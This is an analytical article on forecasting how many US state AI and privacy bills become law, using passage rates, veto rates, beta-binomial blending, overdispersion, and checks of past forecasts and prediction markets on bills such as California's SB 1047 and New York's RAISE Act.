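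The same uncertainty affects AI bills. About 12 percent became law in 2025, but that rate doesn't show at what stage the others failed. If 70 percent of the AI bills that passed one chamber became law, then about 17 percent of all AI bills passed a first chamber. If bills that passed one chamber succeeded as rarely as the 2022 privacy bills, about 42 percent did. A forecaster needs to know which scenario is more accurate to decide how much a first-chamber vote should change a forecast. The annual counts don't show this, but the data are in the action histories of individual bills.

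Missing the crossover deadline is also evidence that a bill will fail. If 17 of 100 AI bills pass their first chamber in time, nearly all the eventual laws will come from those 17. In a state without carryover, a forecaster can therefore often drop most of the bills on a list the day the deadline passes.

### Governors' vetoes

Once both chambers have passed a bill, the remaining risk is mostly that the governor will veto it. A forecaster should use the state's own veto rate where possible, because rates differ widely. New York's was about 14 percent in 2023–24, nearly four times Hawaii's.

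Contested technology bills may face a higher risk of veto than other bills in the same state. Of the nine AI bills on the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 list that were awaiting a governor's decision, governors vetoed at least one and perhaps three, or 11 to 33 percent. Governors vetoed comprehensive privacy bills less often. Through 2024, 19 states enacted such laws and governors vetoed one bill, Vermont's.

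Party only partly predicts vetoes. Republican governors facing Democratic legislatures vetoed Virginia's AI bill and Vermont's privacy bill. But Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 and Polis vetoed Colorado's ban on rent-setting software, though both governors are Democrats and Democratic legislators had passed the bills.

In 2026 legislators in Maine and New York became the first to pass statewide pauses on building data centers, according to Brennen. Maine's governor vetoed the bill there, and Governor Hochul had not yet decided on New York's in early July. New York's average veto rate of 14 percent probably understates the chance that she will veto it, since most bills in that average were far less contested.

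## Turning a bill count into a forecast

The chance that a bill passes depends on its state, its subject and the stage it has reached. News reports on state AI legislation usually give only a total. As of March 2026, that total was 1,561 AI-related bills in 45 states, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Legislative Tsunami* (2026). The article lists that figure with MultiState's counts for earlier years, so MultiState is almost certainly the source. Engine's later figure of more than 1,500 bills in 45 states is probably the same count.

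### From 1,561 bills to laws that bind companies

The passage rate has to come from the same tracker as the bill count. By MultiState's figures, 15.6 percent of AI bills became law in 2024 and 11.9 percent in 2025. A count of 1,561 bills would give about 243 laws at the 2024 rate and 186 at the 2025 rate.

Combining one tracker's bill count with another's passage rate can produce very different forecasts. Applying the Vanderbilt database's 2025 rate of 20.6 percent to MultiState's 1,561 bills gives 321 laws, while the Future of Privacy Forum's rate of 9.5 percent gives 149. Bill counts vary about as much as rates. The Free State Foundation reported that NCSL's tracker listed just over 800 AI bills for 2026 on March 20, about half of MultiState's number.

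Most AI laws put no duties on private companies. MultiState found such duties in 26 of the 136 laws from 2025 that it had reviewed by November, or 19 percent. At that rate, 186 to 243 laws would include about 36 to 47 that put duties on companies. The final count in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, 28 of 144, gives the same range. Stricter definitions give lower ranges. Hayden's share for 2023 through 2025, 33 of 276, gives 22 to 29 laws, and counting only laws that put duties on AI developers (10 of 136) gives 14 to 18.

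So a headline of 1,561 bills implies roughly 40 laws that companies would have to follow, or two or three for every hundred bills.

### Carryover and late bills

The March count probably includes bills that 23 states carried over from 2025, which would inflate it. It also leaves out bills that legislators filed after March, which lowers it.

MultiState doesn't publish the number of carried-over bills, but NCSL's figures allow a guess. In 2025 NCSL counted about 1,000 AI bills and MultiState counted 1,208. If the same ratio held in 2026, NCSL's 800 bills would correspond to about 966 of the bills in MultiState's 2026 count, and the other 595 or so would be left over from 2025. If NCSL's 800 already includes some old bills, the leftover group is larger. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) also describes many bills held over from 2025,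 in addition to at least 240 new ones by February 1.

The table allows for a fifth more new bills after March, with 2025 as a guide. Frazier and Thierer counted about 1,000 AI bills by May of that year, some of them federal, and MultiState's total for the year was 21 percent higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's count of chatbot bills grew by about a quarter during 2026, from nearly 100 to nearly 126. The table also uses a guess that carried-over bills pass at half the rate of new ones, because the legislature has already left them unfinished once.

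| Step | Laws at the 2025 rate | Laws at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,561 bills | 186 | 243 |
| New bills only (966) | 115 | 151 |
| New bills, with a fifth more after March (1,159) | 138 | 181 |
| The same, plus 595 carried-over bills at half the rate | 174 | 227 |

The two corrections mostly cancel, so the final estimate is only about 7 percent below the crude one. By this estimate, making only one correction would have produced a worse forecast than making neither.

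### The estimate and the 2026 outcome

MultiState has not yet published its count of 2026 laws. NYU's midyear count projects to 143 to 150 AI laws for the full year. MultiState counted about 9 percent fewer laws than NYU in 2025. If that gap holds, its 2026 total would be around 130 to 136, well below every figure in the last row of the table. The crude estimate of 186 would be about 40 percent too high, and the estimate of 243 more than 80 percent too high.

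The same method would also have predicted too many laws for 2025 (188, when the actual number was 144), because the number of bills grew faster than the number of laws.

A cruder method ignores the bills and predicts the same number of laws as last year. For 2025 it would have predicted 99, about as far below the actual 144 as the bill-count forecast of 188 was above it. It does much better for 2026. Subtracting the ten laws passed by states that held no session in 2026 leaves 134, in the middle of the likely range. Averaging the two methods would have given almost exactly the right number for 2025 and about 160 for 2026, which is still too high. Two years are too few to choose a method, but they suggest that a forecast based only on bill counts needs to be lowered when the count is growing quickly.

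The forecast of 36 to 47 laws that bind companies may prove more accurate than the forecast for all laws. By July 1, 2026, according to Brennen, states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six restricting health insurers' use of AI. Colorado's replacement act and Maryland's ban on surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to set prices, bring the number to at least 22. Illinois then enacted its audit law, and California's governor signed bills on automated dismissals, neural data at work, notice of AI-related layoffs, and AI use by lawyers and in health care, according to MultiState. The full-year total of laws binding companies will likely exceed 30. If so, the forecast set the number of all laws too high and the share binding companies too low, and the two errors offset each other. That share rose from 2025 because legislators had moved from deepfakes, where most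 laws punish the person who makes one, to chatbots, where the laws put duties on the operator.

### Adding up the states

A national rate assumes that this year's bills come from the same states as last year's. In 2026 they didn't, because Texas held no session, and it had filed the second-largest number of AI bills in Quorum's 2025 count. Adding up the states avoids the problem:

**Expected laws = the sum, over all states, of (bills in the state × the state's passage rate × the subject adjustment)**

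The state's passage rate is the share of all its bills that become law. The subject adjustment is the number of past bills on the subject that became law, divided by the number expected from state passage rates alone.

The ten states with the most AI bills in Quorum's count had 457 in the first half of 2025. At those states' general passage rates, and after correcting for double counting in New York and Minnesota, about 76 of the bills, or 16.6 percent, would have become law. AI bills actually passed at 11.9 percent nationally, so the adjustment for AI bills is 11.9 divided by 16.6, or 0.72. This is rough because it compares ten states with fifty and one tracker's bills with another's. The true figure is probably lower, since the other forty states include Colorado and Utah, which pass most of their bills.

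The table applies the formula to three states. New York's rate is 4.4 percent, which is the 714 laws it enacted in 2025 divided by van Erven's count of 16,078 bills.

| State | AI bills, first half of 2025 | State passage rate | Expected laws, by the formula | Expected laws, at 11.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 105 | 4.4% | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Texas | 67 | 16.6% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| California | 56 | 34.6% | 14.0 | 6.7 |

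The three-state totals are similar (25 and 27), but the distribution among the states is nearly reversed. In 2025 New York introduced the most AI legislation and Texas passed the most, according to a Brookings study that The Weaker Party's *From Brookings* (2026) reposted. Unlike the national rate, the formula predicts that pattern for those two states. California's expected lead would not have appeared in Brookings' data, which dated from June, because the state's governor signs most of the year's laws in the fall.

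Colorado provides a small independent check on the formula. Multiplying the state's general passage rate of about 70 percent by 0.72 gives an AI bill a 50 percent chance of becoming law. CAID lists 38 Colorado bills since 2021 that are mainly about AI, and 13 had become law. Without the nine from 2026, most of which were undecided, the rate is at most 13 of 29, or 45 percent. That is much closer to the formula's 50 percent than to the 12 percent national rate or the state's general rate of 70 percent.

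The adjustment for a bill's subject should measure only the difference in passage rates that remains after accounting for the states where the bills were introduced. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, counts 91 bills on transparency and labeling, including 22 in New York and 12 in Texas. A forecaster who measured a low passage rate for transparency bills and then multiplied it by New York's low rate would count New York's effect twice, because the New York bills already lower the rate for the subject.

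The formula can also be used to estimate the number of AI laws Texas will pass in 2027. Texas legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by November 20, 2026. Multiplying 30 by 16.6 percent and then by 0.72 gives between three and four laws, and more filings are still to come. But Democrats won the Texas governorship and the state House in November, according to MultiState, and van Erven's rate for Texas comes from a session under Republican control. A formula based on past rates can't account for that change, so a forecaster should widen the range for Texas.

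### Blending a small sample with a broad rate

Adjusting a forecast for a bill's subject is less reliable when the subject is narrow, because the samples are tiny. Brookings' June 2025 data had 13 bills on AI in employment, six of which governors had signed. Taken literally, that is a passage rate of 46 percent, nearly four times the rate for AI bills in general.

To forecast from a small sample of bills, statisticians start from the broad passage rate and adjust it using the sample. They usually do this with a beta-binomial model. The model treats a subject's true passage rate as unknown and describes the forecaster's uncertainty about it with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers define the curve, and they work like counts of imaginary past bills that passed and failed.

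Suppose the forecaster begins with 50 imaginary bills, 6 passed and 44 failed. Their average is 12 percent, the 2025 rate for AI bills. Updating on real bills means adding them to the imaginary ones:

Blended rate = (imaginary passes + real passes) ÷ (imaginary bills + real bills)

For employment this is (6 + 6) ÷ (50 + 13) = 12/63, or 19 percent. The 13 real bills get about a fifth of the weight in this estimate, and the broad rate gets the rest. The model's range for the true rate is roughly 10 to 30 percent.

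| Subject, June 2025 | Signed | Raw rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in employment | 6 of 13 | 46% | 19% |
| Elections | 0 of 33 | 0% | 7% |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 0 of 53 | 0% | 6% |

The number of imaginary bills depends on how much the forecaster thinks true passage rates differ between subjects. Using 50 assumes that these rates typically lie within 4 or 5 points of 12 percent. The four main categories in the Virginia Commonwealth University analysis ranged from 9 to 21 percent, which suggests a spread of about that size. The employment estimate would be 31 percent with 10 imaginary bills and 14 percent with 200. The forecaster should choose the number before looking at the sample.

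In 2025 the blend moved both extreme estimates in the right direction, but it still ranked employment far above deepfakes. By November MultiState had counted 65 deepfake laws for the year, while none of the 26 laws it listed with duties on private companies was specifically about employment. Blending corrects for a small sample, but it can't correct for the many bills that were still pending in the June figures.

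### Bills that rise and fall together

The arithmetic so far gives an average. To give a range, a forecaster also needs to know how far results scatter around that average. The privacy record shows that the easiest assumption, that each bill passes or fails independently, can be badly wrong.

In 2024 states enacted seven of the 41 comprehensive privacy bills IAPP counted, a rate of 17 percent. By April 30, 2025, IAPP had counted 39 more bills, none of which passed. At the 2024 rate, six or seven would have passed. If each bill had an independent 17 percent chance, the probability that none would pass was 0.83^39, or about 0.07 percent.

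Part of the mistake was using the 2024 rate, because 2024 was an unusually good year for privacy bills. At the 8 percent average for 2018 through 2024, the chance of 39 failures is about 3.5 percent, which is unlikely but not astonishing. The rest of the mistake was treating the bills as independent. Foley's explanations for 2025, such as legislators' attention to children's privacy and AI, would each lower the chances of many bills at once. So would the White House's 2026 efforts against state AI laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that these efforts included direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

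The number of states passing a first privacy law varies more from year to year than it would if states decided independently, which is called overdispersion. From 2021 through 2026, the yearly counts were 2, 2, 7, 7, 0 and 4. Between 31 and 49 states had no law at the start of each year, and on average 9 percent of them passed one. Independent decisions at that rate would mostly have produced two to seven laws a year in the early years and one to five in the later ones. By this rough measure, the actual variance was about 2.5 times as large as independence predicts.

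This hardly changes a forecast's midpoint but greatly changes the chances of extreme years. For 2027, the table applies the 9 percent rate to the 27 states without a privacy law.

| New privacy laws in 2027 | Independent states | With the 2021–26 overdispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of none | 8% | about 17% |
| Chance of six or more | 3% | about 9% |

A forecaster who assumes independence would treat both another empty year and another 2023 as remote. Together they have roughly a one-in-four chance.

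The effect is larger for AI because a shared cause can affect more bills. If 1,561 bills each had an independent 11.9 percent chance of becoming law, the total would fall between 161 and 211 laws 95 percent of the time. The likely total for 2026 is far outside that range. Applying the privacy laws' overdispersion widens the range to 146 to 226, which still excludes the likely total. If bills passed or failed in groups of ten (an invented figure, though a single committee chair can stop that many), the range would be 107 to 265 and would include it. This wider range fits what has happened to AI bills since 2024.

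Shared causes can also push results up. Legislators in both parties took up companion chatbots at the same time, and the number of states passing laws on them rose from two in 2025 to 14 in half a year. A 2026 range based on independent chances at the 2025 pace would have missed this increase too.

### Many unlikely bills

Even when each bill will probably fail, there can be a good chance that at least one passes. Suppose twenty states are each considering one bill on some subject, and each bill independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming law. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one becomes law.

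That figure also assumes that the bills' outcomes are independent. If the year is equally likely to be good or bad for the subject, and each bill has a 9 percent chance in a good year and a 1 percent chance in a bad one, the average is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one law drops to 52 percent. If all twenty bills passed or failed together, that chance would be 5 percent. Overdispersion therefore makes it less likely that any bill passes and more likely that many do.

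Bills on the most advanced AI models followed this pattern in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named six states (Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah) where legislators had introduced bills on catastrophic risks from such models. If each state had a 12 percent chance of enacting one, the chance that at least one state would do so was 54 percent, and Illinois did. A forecaster should have rated enactment unlikely in each state but slightly more likely than not in at least one of the six.

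For companies, the one bill that passed can matter more than the five that failed. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but endorsed the Illinois one. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI used the term "reverse federalism" for rules in a handful of big states becoming the norm nationwide. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan use the term "Sacramento effect" for New York's decision to match California's law.

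A count of expected laws treats every state alike. A company can correct for this by multiplying each bill's chance of becoming law by the share of its business the bill would affect. Suppose it has 12 percent of its users in California and 1 percent in each of ten small states, and one bill in each of the eleven states has a 30 percent chance. On average, the ten small states would produce three laws covering 3 percent of the company's users, while California would produce 0.3 of a law covering 3.6 percent. The company should therefore watch the California bill more closely than the other ten combined. User share still understates California's weight in AI, because many leading developers are based there.

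### How past forecasts turned out

Public forecasts about state technology laws are common but seldom precise. Many predict that activity will continue, which is very likely to be true. For example, CCIA expects continued activity on AI in 2027. The forecasts below were specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State AI lawmaking will speed up in 2025 | Right: bills rose 90 percent and laws 45 percent |
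| More states will pass comprehensive privacy laws in 2025 | Wrong: none did |
| Legislators will try to copy Colorado's AI law in 2025 | Right about the bills, but none became law |
| Most state AI regulation in 2025 will focus on discrimination | Wrong: the largest group of laws was on deepfakes |
| Chatbots will be the busiest AI subject in 2026 | Right: more than 100 bills and 14 laws by July 1 |
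| The number of AI laws will grow again in 2026 | Probably wrong |
| The parties will diverge further on technology in 2026 | Mostly wrong for AI |

Forecasts of bill volume did well. In October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* reported that observers expected states to do more on AI, with Congress inactive. The trade association BSA had counted at least 407 AI bills that year, up from 191 in 2023, and the number kept growing.

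The forecast that failed most completely was that privacy laws would keep spreading in 2025. Foley writes that many observers assumed they would. Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. State Privacy Landscape* reported that stakeholders were anticipating another year of expansion, though the group declined to predict which states would act. A year later, in *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. Privacy and AI*, the group declined again and called predictions unwise. The observers had extended a trend of seven laws a year from only two years of data. In January 2026, Foley guessed that some stalled bills might come back that year, and Oklahoma's did.

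Forecasts about Colorado's AI law show why it matters whether a prediction is about bills or laws. In late 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and Zeve Sanderson of NYU centers predicted that legislators would try to replicate some version of it, as Pluribus News reported, and legislators did try. Adam Thierer went further in R Street Institute's *The Biggest Tech and Environmental Issues to Watch in 2025* (2025), predicting that most state AI regulation that year would follow Colorado's focus on discrimination. By July, every other comprehensive state AI bill had stalled, been vetoed or lost most of its content, according to Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025), which also notes that lobbyists had been warning of dozens of different state laws. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) says the Colorado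 law had seemed poised to lead a wave, but the momentum fizzled.

Dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination all failed in 2025, which Brennen and colleagues called one of the year's most surprising developments. How surprising it was depends on the number of bills, and MultiState found only about a dozen that would put broad duties on companies that use AI. If each bill independently had a 12 percent chance of becoming law, a dozen would all fail 22 percent of the time and three dozen would all fail 1 percent of the time. Because the bills resembled one another and faced the same opponents, the chance of three dozen failures was higher than 1 percent.

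The model has not recovered since. Brennen described the first half of 2026 as the near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. The main exception was New York, where, according to Engine, the Senate passed a Colorado-style bill and sent it to the Assembly in June.

NYU's chatbot forecast was the most useful of these forecasts because it named a narrow subject a year in advance. Brennen was grading his own center's work when he recalled it in July 2026, but Engine separately found that chatbot legislation far outpaced every other kind of AI legislation. MultiState had also expected chatbots and children's safety to lead in 2026. Both organizations did less well on other points. MultiState predicted growth in enacted laws as well as in bills. Brennen and colleagues expected the divide between red and blue states to deepen, but by July Brennen saw more alignment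 between the parties on AI, with Republican and Democratic states passing laws on many of the same subjects. His group correctly warned that short sessions and the midterm elections might slow legislatures down.

### Prediction markets on single bills

People have also bet on individual state AI bills. On Manifold, a site where users trade mostly in play money, the price of a question works as a probability.

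The best-documented case is California's SB 1047 in September 2024, after the legislature had passed it and before Governor Newsom decided. In the forum thread *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one user asked why the market was so far above the 15 percent base rate of vetoes. Commenters pointed to opposition from Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House. One of them believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. Another commenter said he hadn't seen evidence, apart from the market itself, that the chance of a veto should be higher than the base rate. Later that month, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed related questions at 75 percent for a veto and 26 percent for the bill becoming law. A question copied from Metaculus, another forecasting site, stood at 23 percent.

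Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. The base rate of vetoes implied an 85 percent chance that it would become law. The traders were right to move away from that figure, because most of the bills used to calculate it had no national campaign against them.

Markets did less well in 2025. At the end of January, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was at 51 percent, and it resolved yes in October, after Newsom signed SB 53. That was a much better starting point than the 12 percent rate for a single AI bill, which is reasonable because any AI safety bill would have counted. A related question about a New York AI safety bill in 2025 was at 25 percent in January and 24 percent in June. New York enacted the RAISE Act on December 19 (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). The question's title doesn't make clear whether a "bill" had to become law, which may have kept some traders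 away.

Better-written questions define what counts. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* counted only a substantively similar bill and excluded any version so weak that it did essentially nothing. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)*, opened in November 2025, specified that a veto would settle it even if legislators later overrode the veto. Hochul signed the act in December, which settled the question as yes, although legislative leaders had already agreed to rewrite it.

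Three bills are far too few to show whether markets beat base rates in general. A fair test would need prices recorded on the same day for many bills, including those that attract little or no betting.

The next forecasts to check are MultiState's for 2027. It expects state AI regulation to rebound after stalling early in 2026, and it expects Democratic gains in November to bring stronger AI safety laws in California, New Mexico, Oregon, Massachusetts and Maryland. The number of laws is fairly likely to rebound because four more legislatures will be in session. The forecast about the five states is more likely to be wrong, so it is a more informative test, and its outcome should be clear by the end of 2027.
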